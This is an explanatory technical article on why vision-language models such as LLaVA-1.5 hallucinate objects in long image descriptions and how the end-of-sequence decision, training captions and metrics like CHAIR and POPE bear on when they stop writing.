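# Teaching vision-language models when to stop describing an image

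## How a vision-language model writes a description, ends it and is scored

A vision-language model is a language model that also receives an image, encoded as tokens, and writes text about it. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about them, and produce captions for training other models. The text often mentions things that are not in the image. Researchers call a statement about the image that the image does not support a hallucination, though in most experiments on the subject the term covers only named objects that are absent.

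Some of the usual explanations are that the image encoder misses fine detail, or that the language model adds objects that usually appear together, such as a chair when there is a table. Another is that the model may stop too late, because it has to end the description itself with no indication of how much there is to say about the picture.

### From image to text

LLaVA is an open model described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). Most of the experiments on this question use its successor, LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA joins two existing networks, an image encoder that turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors and a language decoder that writes text. A single matrix converts each feature vector into the format the decoder uses for tokens (words or pieces of words). The decoder receives these visual tokens, then the user's request, and continues the sequence.

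It continues one token at a time. At each step the decoder computes a score, the logit, for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. Greedy decoding, used in most of the experiments, takes the most probable token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

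Nothing in this loop ends it, so the vocabulary includes a special end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and the output ends when the model chooses it. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between ending the output and writing another token the EOS decision. The model faces this decision at every step, even halfway through "a brown dog", but *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) notes that in practice the EOS token is a serious candidate only after a full stop.

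In an invented example, the model has just finished a sentence and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next: "The" with a logit of 2.0, the EOS token with 1.5 and "In" with 1.0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 51, 31 and 19 percent. Greedy decoding picks "The" because it is the most probable, so the description continues despite the 31 percent probability of stopping.

### Where the model learns how long a description should be

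A decoder trained only on text has not yet learned how to respond to a request like "describe this image in detail". Developers teach it through instruction tuning, in which they train the model on requests paired with suitable answers. They adjust its weights so that each token of the answer becomes more probable given the image, the request and the answer so far. These tokens include the marker that ends the answer. Liu and colleagues state that the model learns to predict both the answers and where to stop. The model therefore also learns from the training answers how long its own answers should be.

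A text-only version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time, wrote LLaVA's training answers without seeing the images. Liu and colleagues gave it the short captions and labelled object boxes that people had made for photographs in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. In their printed example, the input consists of five one-line captions about people loading luggage into a car, plus coordinates for persons, backpacks and suitcases. GPT-4 turned this into a paragraph that places one person near the left side of the vehicle, one in the middle and one on the right. The full set, LLaVA-Instruction, has 158,000 samples: 58,000 conversations, 77,000 reasoning answers and 23,000 detailed descriptions. Later work calls the detailed descriptions Detail23K and uses them heavily, because the model learns to write long captions from them.

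The level of detail in these paragraphs thus depends on what human annotators recorded, which can differ a good deal from what LLaVA's encoder can make out. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *HallE-Control*, inspected the data and found that GPT-4 had added no absent objects of its own. The problem was that the COCO object lists it had to work into its text include objects so small, blurred or hidden that people struggle to find them. LLaVA's image encoder also stays frozen during training, so a caption that mentions a barely visible cup cannot make the encoder better at detecting cups. It can only change how the rest of the model uses the encoder's output.

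### Counting absent objects

The standard measure of object hallucination is older than these models. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced CHAIR in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It comes in two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

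A script looks for words that match COCO's 80 object classes. It uses a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person, and it checks for compounds, so "hot dog" does not count as a dog. An object counts as present if either the labelled outlines or the human captions contain it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because the outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables, while people writing captions leave out much of what is in the scene.

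Neither form rewards a model for mentioning anything, so researchers also report recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption names. For example, an image might contain a dog, a frisbee, a person and a car. A short caption mentions a dog, a frisbee and a bench. A longer one mentions the same three, then a person, a handbag and a cup.

| Caption | Objects named | Absent from the image | CHAIR_i | Recall |
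|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | dog, frisbee, bench | bench | 1/3 | 2/4 |
| Long | dog, frisbee, bench, person, handbag, cup | bench, handbag, cup | 3/6 | 3/4 |

Both captions get the same CHAIR_s score, since each contains at least one absent object. The short caption scores better on CHAIR_i, and the long one scores better on recall. If the long caption had stopped right after mentioning the person, its CHAIR_i would have been better (1/4) and its recall the same (3/4). Neither caption mentions the car.

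CHAIR_i counts every mention of an object, including repeats, which matters for long texts. If the long caption mentioned the dog three more times, its CHAIR_i would fall from 3/6 to 3/9, even though it contained the same number of errors. Such repeats are common. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with four further-trained versions of it and found that 57 to 65 percent of object mentions on COCO repeat a category the same caption has already named.

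The other common benchmark for descriptions is *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It consists of 1,004 images on which annotators marked all visible objects, even the carpet and the floor. AMBER has its own CHAIR score and a recall score named Cover. It computes a rate for each description and averages the rates, whereas CHAIR on COCO pools the mentions from all captions before dividing (*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, 2025). Pooling gives more weight to captions with many object mentions. If the two captions above belonged to two different images, pooling would give 4/9 (44 percent) and averaging would give 5/12 (42 percent).

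### How far to trust the scores

CHAIR depends heavily on how much the model writes, so a score is hard to interpret without the caption length and recall. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) prompted several models with two nearly equivalent requests, one for "a short caption" and one for "a brief description". With the second wording, LLaVA's captions grew from 64 to 91 words on average, and its CHAIR_s rose from 32.7 to 62.7 percent. Zhai and colleagues found that InstructBLIP, another model from that year, had a CHAIR_s of only 1.4 percent, but it named just 0.8 objects per caption. On a different set of images, with GPT-4 as the judge and captions of about 108 words, 72 percent of InstructBLIP's captions mentioned absent objects.

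The script also makes mistakes, and these weigh more on newer models. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, ran LLaVA-1.5-7B beside Qwen3-VL-8B, a more recent open model of similar size, with these results (all in percent except the token counts):

| Model | COCO CHAIR_s | COCO CHAIR_i | COCO recall | Tokens per COCO caption | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0 | 14.0 | 80.1 | 118 | 7.7 | 51.7 |
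| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.8 | 9.5 | 78.8 | 402 | 7.6 | 74.5 |

Wang and Lai found that 127 of the newer model's 440 counted hallucinations were errors by the scoring script, which counted the colour orange as a fruit, "seated" as a seat, and "no dog" as a dog. These errors made the newer model appear to mention absent objects in more of its captions than LLaVA does. Removing such errors from both models' scores lowers the newer model's CHAIR_s to 46.0 percent and hardly changes LLaVA's (49.4 percent), so the newer model now has the lower rate.

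Qwen3-VL-8B writes more than three times as much as LLaVA and names no larger share of the COCO objects, yet its Cover score on AMBER is 23 points higher. Presumably much of the extra text describes things outside COCO's 80 object classes, which CHAIR doesn't score. So when an experiment on COCO finds that shorter captions lose little recall, the result applies only to those 80 classes.

Neither benchmark's object count covers a wrong colour or a misread sign, so people have to check for those. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) had annotators check about 104,000 sentences, most of them from recent captioning models. They found errors in 6.5 percent of the sentences by GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, and in 26.6 percent of those by ShareGPT, the highest rate they cite. For many of the models, the most common errors were in attributes such as colour and texture. Stronger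 models still hallucinate, but less often and in ways that are harder to spot.

POPE, which Li and colleagues proposed as a steadier alternative to CHAIR, asks the model yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and scores the answers instead of a description. Half of the questions are about objects in the image and half are about absent ones. Li and colleagues pick the absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or, in the "adversarial" version, from the objects that most often appear together with those in the image. Because of the even split, a model that says yes to everything gets half of the answers wrong. One early model, mPLUG-Owl, answered yes to 96 percent of the questions when the absent objects were picked at random, and got 53 percent right. The usual COCO version has 9,000 questions.

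POPE measures whether a model can recognise an object when asked about it, not whether the model mentions absent objects unprompted. Because every answer is a single word, POPE also barely tests when a model decides to stop. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, the model Shikra scored best of four on POPE but had the highest hallucination rate in long captions.

### Writing less

If long captions contain more errors, the obvious remedy is to shorten them, and three crude methods do this without any training. Truncation keeps only a fixed share of each caption, such as the first 70 percent of the words. A length penalty adds more to the EOS token's score as the text grows. An EOS bias adds the same constant to the EOS token's logit at every step. A positive bias ends the text sooner, and a negative one ends it later. In the invented example above, the EOS token's logit was 0.5 below that of "The".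 A bias of 1.0 raises the EOS logit to 2.5 and its probability to about 55 percent, and the description ends there.

Under greedy decoding, a positive EOS bias only cuts off the end of the original caption, because the model picks the same tokens as it would without the bias until it stops. Truncation also removes only the end, but it does so regardless of how close the model was to stopping, whereas the bias cuts at the first point where the model was already close. None of these methods gives the model new information about the picture, so they are useful baselines for more elaborate methods.

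Stopping a description earlier works because errors are more common towards the end. Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, split 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5 into sentences and checked the objects in each. Hallucinations made up 4.1 percent of object mentions in the first sentence, 6.8 percent in the second, 9.7 percent in the third and 17.9 percent from the fourth onwards. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, also found that captions mention fewer real objects and more absent ones as they go on. Across eight models, *IKOD* (2025) found that hallucinated mentions come 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the caption than correct ones. Position alone does not reveal a cause, though, because captions tend to start with the large, obvious subject and turn later to the background, which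 is harder to see.

Yue and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to a failure to stop. Every model has a perceptual limit, beyond which it cannot reliably tell from the image whether a detail is true. They argue that a model trained on captions more detailed than its own perception learns to write past this limit by guessing. If they are right, a model that ended its description at the limit would omit many false statements and few true ones, as the long caption would have if it had stopped after the person. Stopping there would not have removed the bench, which the caption mentioned before the person. Yue and colleagues call the failure to stop only the simplest of several sources of hallucination.

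## What the model takes into account when it decides to stop

A model can end a description at its perceptual limit only if the probability of the EOS token depends on the picture. It might not, because training captions have a typical length and a model could fit them just by making the EOS token more probable as the text grows. *The Devil is in the EOS* (Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) describes an experiment in which Newman and colleagues trained a model on strings of nested brackets. They found that it could handle strings up to ten times longer than its training examples if those examples had no EOS token. Their explanation was that learning to predict the EOS token gives the network an implicit counter of length.

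Using samples of 500 captions from Detail23K, Yue and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B relies on more than the length of its description when it decides to stop. They traced which parts of the input the EOS prediction depends on, then altered the image or the text to see how the probability of the EOS token changed.

### Which parts of the input matter

Information moves between tokens through attention. In each of the decoder's 32 layers, every position gives a weight to each position before it and takes in information in proportion to those weights. A large weight doesn't guarantee influence, because the information may make no difference to the prediction. Yue and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to that weight:

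$$I = \left| A \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} \right|$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of attention weights in one layer, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss at the predicted token (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that token), and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The saliency $I(i,j)$ roughly estimates how much the loss would change without the link from position $j$ to position $i$. For example, a link with a weight of only 0.05 but a gradient of −2 would score 0.10, and so matter more than a link with a weight of 0.30 and a gradient of 0.1, which would score 0.03.

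Yue and colleagues sorted the links into the predicted position by where they start: in the image, in earlier sentences or in the current sentence. They then calculated each group's share of the layer's total for the EOS token and, for comparison, for a random word among the last ten tokens of the final sentence. Both follow the same earlier sentences, so the amount of earlier text can't explain a difference between them.

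The current sentence mattered about as much as all the earlier sentences together when the model predicted the ordinary word, although it is much shorter. The earlier sentences mattered much more than the current one when the model predicted the EOS token. Yue and colleagues infer that the EOS prediction depends on the whole description so far, and they conjecture that the model assesses whether the description is complete.

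The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the ordinary words come from the middle of a sentence, where the last few words largely determine what can follow, whereas the EOS token comes after a full stop. The first word of a new sentence might depend on earlier sentences as much as the EOS token does, since a new sentence has to cover something new. Comparing the EOS token with those first words would have separated the effect of ending the text from the effect of ending a sentence.

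An appendix to the same paper suggests another reason for caution. In the lower layers, information from a sentence's words collects at its full stop, and the higher layers pass it on from there. The model predicts the EOS token from the position of the last full stop, so that position may already hold a summary of the current sentence. The model would then need less information from that sentence's other tokens.

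The saliency analysis is weak evidence for the completeness hypothesis, because a model that only tracked length would also depend on earlier text. A large share of saliency on earlier sentences doesn't show whether the model relates them to the picture.

### Changing the image or the text

In the second analysis, Yue and colleagues tested that relation directly. They gave the model an image with its complete training caption and recorded the probability of the EOS token after each full stop. Because the model did not generate the text, they could change the image without changing the caption.

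With the original image, the probability rose towards the end of the caption. As Yue and colleagues point out, the model could produce this rise from position alone. They therefore made four changes that leave the length of the text as it was:

- **Noise on the image.** They added random variation to the pixels in 500 small steps, so that less of the scene was recognisable. The same text then covers more of what remains visible. The EOS probability rose notably.
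- **A second image.** They joined a random image to the original, which added things that the caption does not mention. The probability fell.
- **A different image.** They replaced the original with a random image. On average this contains as much as the original did, but the caption no longer describes it. The probability fell here too, so the sheer amount of visual information can't be what sets it.
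- **Hidden text.** They kept the first 30 tokens of the caption in place but stopped the model from attending to them, so that less of the description was available. The probability fell.

A counter that uses only position would have given the same probability in all four cases, so length alone can't explain the results, at least for the three changes to the image. Hiding text is a less clean test, because a counter that attends to earlier tokens would have counted 30 tokens too few and also delayed the end of the description.

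Yue and colleagues conclude that the model compares the text with the image, and that the EOS token becomes more probable as the text covers more of what the model perceives. They base a training loss and a data filter on this conclusion.

The effect of noise is more notable in light of Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, who tested how much the other tokens depend on the image. They also used LLaVA-1.5-7B, but with much heavier noise (step 900 on a scale where 1,000 leaves nothing of the picture). For each generated token they compared its probability with the clean image, $p$, and with the noisy one, $p^*$:

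$$d = \frac{p - p^*}{\max(p, p^*)}$$

A value near zero means that the image hardly affects the token, and Shen and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.25 in either direction. Most tokens fell between −0.25 and 0.25, including most of those that name objects, whether real or hallucinated. In a hypothetical case where noise raised the EOS probability from 20 to 30 percent, $d$ would be −0.33, outside that range. So the image may affect the decision to stop more than it affects many of the words. However, the two experiments used different noise levels, so their results aren't directly comparable.

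### Rival explanations

A model might estimate from the image and the request how long its answer should be and then count down, rather than use a simple counter or check whether the description is complete. It would estimate a short answer for a noisy image and a long one for a double image, without comparing the text with the picture.

There is good evidence that text-only models carry such an estimate. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are weighted sums, to predict the length of an answer from a model's internal activations. On school maths problems, a probe that read Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for the best constant guess. Adding the direction the probe had found to the model's activations made answers longer, and subtracting it made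 them shorter, so the estimate seems to affect the output.

The four changes to image and text separate these explanations only in part. The table gives the direction in which each explanation would move the EOS probability, assuming that any counting relies on position:

| Change | Counter only | Length estimated from the image | Completeness | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the image | none | up | up | up |
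| Second image joined on | none | down | down | down |
| Image replaced | none | little on average | down | down |
| First 30 text tokens hidden | none | none | down | down |

Replacing the image with a random one is the most informative test here. The new image would need a longer caption in some cases and a shorter one in others, so an estimate made in advance should change little on average.

But this test has its own problem, because in training the EOS token always followed a caption that matched its image. A model that has learned this might make the EOS token less probable after any mismatch, whether or not anything remains to be described. It would still have to compare the text with the image, but for accuracy rather than completeness. Models seem capable of a similar comparison. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues,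 2025) reports neurons whose activity consistently signals that a word in the text has no counterpart in the image. The paper uses this signal to reinterpret questions and replace unsupported words, not to end the text.

Mismatch alone can't explain the noise result. A caption full of people and furniture also fails to match a picture in which little is recognisable, yet noise made the EOS token more probable. Without completeness, we would need an estimated length to explain the noise result and a mismatch signal to explain the replaced-image result. Completeness explains both, so it is the simpler hypothesis, but the other two mechanisms could still be working together.

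The noise result may also mean that the model stops because it becomes uncertain. However, *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) found that all four text models it tested were more uncertain when their answers were longer. This is only slight evidence against the uncertainty explanation, because it is a correlation and the answers were far shorter than image descriptions.

A model could use both completeness and estimated length to decide when to stop. Merzouk and colleagues also trained a probe to read the activations at every token of the answer. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, it predicted the remaining length better than a countdown from the initial estimate did, by more than a token on average. The estimate therefore appears to change as the model writes. In a vision-language model, the estimate of remaining length could depend on what the image contains and what the text has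 already covered, which would make it in effect a measure of completeness. Applying their method to image descriptions could test this.

### How far the experiment reaches

Noisy images and random pairs of images are unlike almost anything in LLaVA's training data, so the model's responses to them may reveal little about how it handles ordinary photographs with few or many objects. A more natural test would be to carefully edit an object out of a photograph, or to compare photographs that differ only in how much they show.

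The captions raise the opposite concern, because they come from Detail23K, which is part of LLaVA-1.5's training data. The model may have partly memorized where they end. Replacing the image or hiding the opening could then disrupt its recall and lower the EOS probability for reasons unrelated to completeness. The captions were also written by GPT-4, whereas in normal use the model continues its own text, including any mistakes. Yue and colleagues tested only one model, and each result comes from a single run.

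Under greedy decoding, a higher EOS probability ends the text sooner only if EOS becomes the most likely token. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Summary-Guided Decoding* (2024) reports that attention to the image declines as the text grows, so the image may have the least influence late in the text, when the decision to stop matters most.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, came closer to normal use by letting three open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4, write their own descriptions after reducing what was left to describe. In one version, they cropped photographs to a central square with about a third of the original area and re-annotated them by hand, which limited the experiment to 50 images. In another, they put two sentences about the image into the request and asked for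 other details. Hallucinations appeared earlier in the answers, although models that were good at stopping when a description was complete should have finished before running out of things they could recognise.

Zheng and colleagues' explanation also involves completeness, but with the opposite effect. They suggest that when a model runs out of objects it can recognise and the answer still seems incomplete, it adds likely ones. In a follow-up, they kept the request at four sentences and varied how many described the image. Hallucinations came earlier with each added description.

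These results don't contradict those of Yue and colleagues, because Zheng and colleagues measured where hallucinations fall as a fraction of the answer's length, not the EOS probability. The models may have stopped sooner and still started inventing sooner. In the follow-up, the models were also asked for anything else worth mentioning, even if it seemed unimportant, which encourages a model to go on. Still, I think the experiment considerably weakens the practical conclusion, because having less to describe did not reliably make these models stop in time.

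### Complete by whose standard?

Even if the EOS probability follows completeness, the model has learned what counts as complete from its training captions. If those captions usually describe the main subject, then the background, then the mood, a description without the background would count as unfinished. The model would then go on to describe the background even when it is too blurred for the model to make out.

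The standard can also be too low, so that a model stops well before it runs out of things it could describe. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva worked with three models that other developers had tuned on short COCO captions and that stopped after about ten words. After further training that only made the EOS token less probable, one of them, a version of BLIP-2, wrote 34 words on average on one benchmark. Its score for correct and complete detail rose from 37 to 47, but it also hallucinated more.

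Lee found something similar in three of the further-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. On COCO, the original model's captions name 47 to 48 percent of the real object categories that these versions leave out. Some of those may be lucky guesses, since only about 40 percent of the categories that the original model alone names are correct. But they are unlikely to all be guesses, so these versions probably also stop before their perceptual limit.

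One of Zheng and colleagues' methods offers some support for a link between stopping and perception. They replace the EOS token at the end of a description with "There is also", which forces the model to name another object, and treat that object as a probable hallucination. They then check which objects earlier in the description have a similar pattern of attention to the image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this similarity ranks a hallucinated object above a real one 82 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for position in the text. The objects the model names after its own stopping point thus tend to resemble its hallucinations in how it attends to the image, as one would expect if it had little left that it could recognise.

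How well a model stops also depends on how much weight its training gives to the EOS token. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Matter Equally*, studied models that write chest X-ray reports, where an extra sentence can add a finding that the image does not support. The EOS token occurs only once per report, among many stock phrases, so ordinary training gives it little weight. They gave more weight to the EOS token and to disease terms, and report that this improved both the clinical content and where the reports end.

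## How training captions make a model stop too late or too early

The ordinary training loss contains no term for what a model can see. At every position in a training caption, it raises the probability of the token that comes next, and that token is the EOS token only once, at the very end. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token. Its derivative with respect to the EOS logit follows from the softmax formula:

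$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{\text{EOS}}} = \begin{cases} p_{\text{EOS}} - 1 & \text{where the caption ends} \\ p_{\text{EOS}} & \text{where it continues} \end{cases}$$

Training moves the logit in the opposite direction to the derivative, so the EOS token's score rises at the end of the caption and falls everywhere else, most sharply where the model was most likely to stop. If a model gives the EOS token a probability of 60 percent after the third sentence of a five-sentence caption, training pushes it strongly to continue, even if it can't make out anything the last two sentences describe.

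In a hypothetical example, 100 photographs look much the same to the model. Twenty of their captions end after the third sentence, and the other 80 go on to mention a cup that is too small for the image encoder to detect. The loss is lowest when the model gives the EOS token a probability of 20 percent after the third sentence. If any other token, such as "There", has a higher probability, greedy decoding continues the description for all 100 photographs. The model can't detect whether there is a cup, so it names whatever is likely in such a scene. The experiments with altered images suggest that the model can still use the picture to decide when to stop, but it can do so only as far as visible features predict where the training captions end.

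Recent models still learn how long their output should be from their training data. For *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the data company DatologyAI trained small vision-language models on a public dataset, and separately trained the same models on concise, correct answers it selected from that dataset. The models trained on the selected answers used about 30 tokens per question. The largest was 14 percentage points more accurate than the same model trained on the public dataset and, by a rough calculation from the published figures, used little more than half as many tokens. However, the questions had short correct answers, whereas a description has no natural length.

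### Captions with more detail than the model can see

Yue and colleagues tracked the EOS token's log-likelihood (the logarithm of its probability) while LLaVA-7B trained on its instruction data, which includes very detailed captions. They measured it only where the training text ends, which is the only place where the loss pushes it up. It still fell, which suggests that the downward pushes at other positions outweighed the upward ones.

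The curve supports the claim that detailed captions weaken a model's tendency to stop. It doesn't show that the model then writes past its perceptual limit, because the curve would fall the same way if the model had started out giving short answers and was learning to write several sentences. A second training run on equally long captions that mention only clearly visible things would have distinguished the two explanations.

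The experiments for *HallE-Control* in 2023 come closer to the link with perception. Zhai and colleagues compared versions of LLaVA-7B that had learned from different amounts of instruction data, all of it written by GPT-4. The versions described 100 photographs, and GPT-4 checked their captions against lists of labelled objects. Coverage is recall against those lists. (The published table has the headings of the two CHAIR columns the wrong way round. They are in the right order here.)

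| Training examples | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s | Coverage | Objects per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 19.7 | 72 | 32.7 | 9.2 | 92 |
| 158,000 | 25.3 | 82 | 33.6 | 9.3 | 110 |
| 2.4 million (SVIT, another dataset) | 23.3 | 87 | 47.5 | 18.1 | 297 |

CHAIR_i, the share of named objects that aren't in the image, rose from 19.7 to 25.3 percent when the number of training examples increased from 80,000 to 158,000. The captions also became a fifth longer, which could explain part of the rise, but they named hardly any more objects, so the model didn't just add a few doubtful ones at the end.

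The model became slightly better at recognising objects. Its accuracy on POPE rose from 73 to 76 percent with random absent objects and from 60 to 65 percent with frequent ones. Its descriptions still became less accurate, so it has probably learned to mention things without seeing them. That fits Zhai and colleagues' finding that the training captions mention barely visible objects.

They conclude that more instruction data increases hallucination, but the last row of the table doesn't fit that pattern. SVIT has 15 times as many examples as the 158,000-example set and produces captions almost three times as long, yet its CHAIR_i is slightly lower. The content of the captions seems to matter more than their number. Small differences also mean little with only 100 photographs.

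In another experiment, Zhai and colleagues varied how much the model could see. They gave a version of LLaVA with a larger decoder (13 billion parameters) images at three resolutions:

| Image width in pixels | CHAIR_i | Coverage | Objects per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 21.7 | 32.0 | 9.1 | 110 |
| 224 | 19.3 | 32.8 | 9.2 | 113 |
| 336 | 16.0 | 33.4 | 8.9 | 109 |

Sharper images reduced hallucination, as expected if many errors come from details the encoder can't resolve. But the last two columns show that the model wrote as much and named as many objects with the blurriest images as with the sharpest. If it stopped when it could make out nothing more, it should have written less about the blurriest images.

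This seems to conflict with the finding that adding noise to the image makes the EOS token more probable. The noise may have had that effect because the model had trained on clear pictures, so noisy ones were unlike its training data. The 224-pixel and 336-pixel versions use different encoders, so each presumably trained at its own resolution and learned to write captions of the usual length for those images.

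The five figures in the 112-pixel row match, to the second decimal, those the paper reports elsewhere for a 7B model at 224 pixels, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. The improvement from 224 to 336 pixels does not depend on the 112-pixel row.

If the mismatch between the captions and what the model perceives is the problem, developers can improve the encoder or change the captions. Some have rewritten captions to suit a particular model. Zhai and colleagues instead added an adjustable layer that controls how many inferred objects the model mentions.

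### Captions with less detail than the model can see

The same loss can also make a model stop too soon. The older evidence comes from text-only models. Besides the bracket strings, *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* uses SCAN, a task in which a network turns commands such as "walk left twice" into a list of actions. Newman and colleagues trained the network on short lists and tested it on longer ones.

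A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, was trained on lists of up to 40 actions and got none of the longer lists right. When the researchers prevented it from choosing the end-of-sequence (EOS) token and cut its output at the correct length, it got 97 percent of them right. The network could produce the right actions for nearly all the longer lists, but it had not learned where to end them.

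Training with an EOS token can also damage the content. On the long bracket strings, networks trained to predict the EOS token scored 0.60 to 0.68 for closing brackets correctly, while those trained without it scored 0.86 to 0.98. In the networks trained with EOS, activations varied with position in the string, and beyond the training length they drifted outside the range they had occupied in training. In German-to-English translation, however, leaving out the EOS token brought no consistent benefit. The effect is therefore clearest in artificial tasks, with small networks that had never been trained on longer text, whereas a vision-language model starts from a language model that has been trained on a great deal of it.

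Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva rely on that earlier experience to lengthen the output of their three models tuned on short COCO captions. Their method, EOS debiasing, is a form of sequence training, in which the model writes a whole caption and receives a reward for it. The usual gradient is

$$g = -\frac{r}{n} \left( \nabla_\theta \log p(w_1) + \dots + \nabla_\theta \log p(w_n) \right)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens of the caption, and $r$ is the reward, for instance a score for similarity to human captions. A high reward makes all the tokens in the caption more probable. EOS debiasing drops the reward and keeps only the last token, which is always the EOS token:

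$$g = \nabla_\theta \log p(w_n)$$

Without the minus sign, each training step makes the model slightly less likely to stop where it just stopped. This amounts to a reward of −1 for the EOS token and 0 for any other token. The method needs no reference captions and doesn't check whether the added text is true. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva trained only the small part connecting each model's encoder to its decoder. They used a very low learning rate, because higher ones led to degenerate text, and stopped training once captions reached 60 tokens.

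The results on COCO, with recall and CHAIR_i in percent, show what the models gained and lost:

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | CHAIR_i before | CHAIR_i after | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with OPT decoder | 48.6 | 60.8 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 12 | 34 |
| BLIP-2 with FlanT5 decoder | 43.8 | 60.8 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 10 | 44 |
| PaliGemma | 54.9 | 57.9 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 10 | 23 |

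TinyLLaVA, a model of similar size trained on detailed descriptions, reaches a recall of 62.8 percent with a CHAIR_i of 6.3 percent. BLIP-2 with the OPT decoder gets close to both figures without training on any detailed captions. PaliGemma gains much less recall but also adds few errors.

A retrieval test makes it unlikely that the higher recall comes only from guessing objects that are common in such scenes. A separate model had to find the right photograph among 1,000 street scenes from the caption alone. It succeeded 27 percent of the time with PaliGemma's original captions and 59 percent with the longer ones. Naming typical objects would not help much to tell one street from another, so the added text must contain real information about the picture, and these models had been stopping well before they had described everything they could recognize.

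### Why simply blocking the EOS token fails

Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva also tried blocking the EOS token while the model writes, which is easier because it needs no training. The captions became longer and scored well for detail, but they were barely readable. On a coherence scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4 rated PaliGemma's captions for one detailed dataset at 3.57 before any change, 1.37 with the EOS token blocked, and 3.23 after EOS debiasing. With the token blocked, one BLIP-2 caption repeated itself in slightly different words and then broke down into line breaks, image tags and the beginning of a web address.

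The softmax formula may explain this. Suppose a finished caption leaves the EOS token with a probability of 95 percent and the next candidate with 2 percent. Blocking the EOS token divides its share among the others in proportion, so the runner-up jumps to 40 percent. But the model's image training included almost no text after a finished caption, so the ranking of the remaining tokens is a poor guide to what should come next. Often the most natural continuation is another short caption of the same picture. Lee saw a milder version of this in preference-trained versions of LLaVA. They wrote more when the EOS score was lowered, but nearly all the additional object mentions were repeats.

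EOS debiasing changes the model's weights instead, which also affects the words before the end of the caption. The new details often appear in the middle of the sentence. For example, PaliGemma originally described two children hugging in front of a Christmas tree, and after the training it placed the tree in front of a house with lights. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva argue that the penalty makes all captions that lead to an early ending less probable, so the model shifts to sentences with a different structure. This is plausible but incomplete, because they have no simple explanation for why the probability of the EOS token in one of the BLIP-2 models fell, rose substantially and fell again during training.

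BLIP-2 with the OPT decoder, however, became less coherent after the training, with its score falling from 3.24 to 2.54 on the same set of captions. Its developers had used the line-break character as the EOS token instead of OPT's own end marker, so what the decoder had already learned about ending texts probably didn't help much.

EOS debiasing also has no built-in stopping point. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva report that hallucinations and repetitions increase with prolonged training. They limited captions to 60 tokens because longer ones did not fit on their graphics card, so this limit, like the ten-word length of the COCO captions, has little to do with what the models perceive.

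### Length or accumulated text

Stopping too late is harmful because the later parts of a description contain more errors. Some researchers attribute these errors to length itself, because each new word is further from the image. Others attribute them to the accumulated text, which steers the model towards likely words regardless of what the image shows. If length is the cause, a better architecture could make long descriptions safe, but if the accumulated text is the cause, the model would have to check its words against the image again.

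A correlation between length and errors doesn't show that later sentences are riskier, because longer answers have more chances to be wrong. For chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) reports that answers with hallucinations average 1,297 characters and clean ones 402. The link holds even in a recent model, Gemini 3 Flash, where a hallucinated answer is longer than a clean one 90 percent of the time. But if every sentence had the same 5 percent chance of an error, 19 percent of four-sentence answers and 49 percent of 13-sentence answers would still contain at least one.

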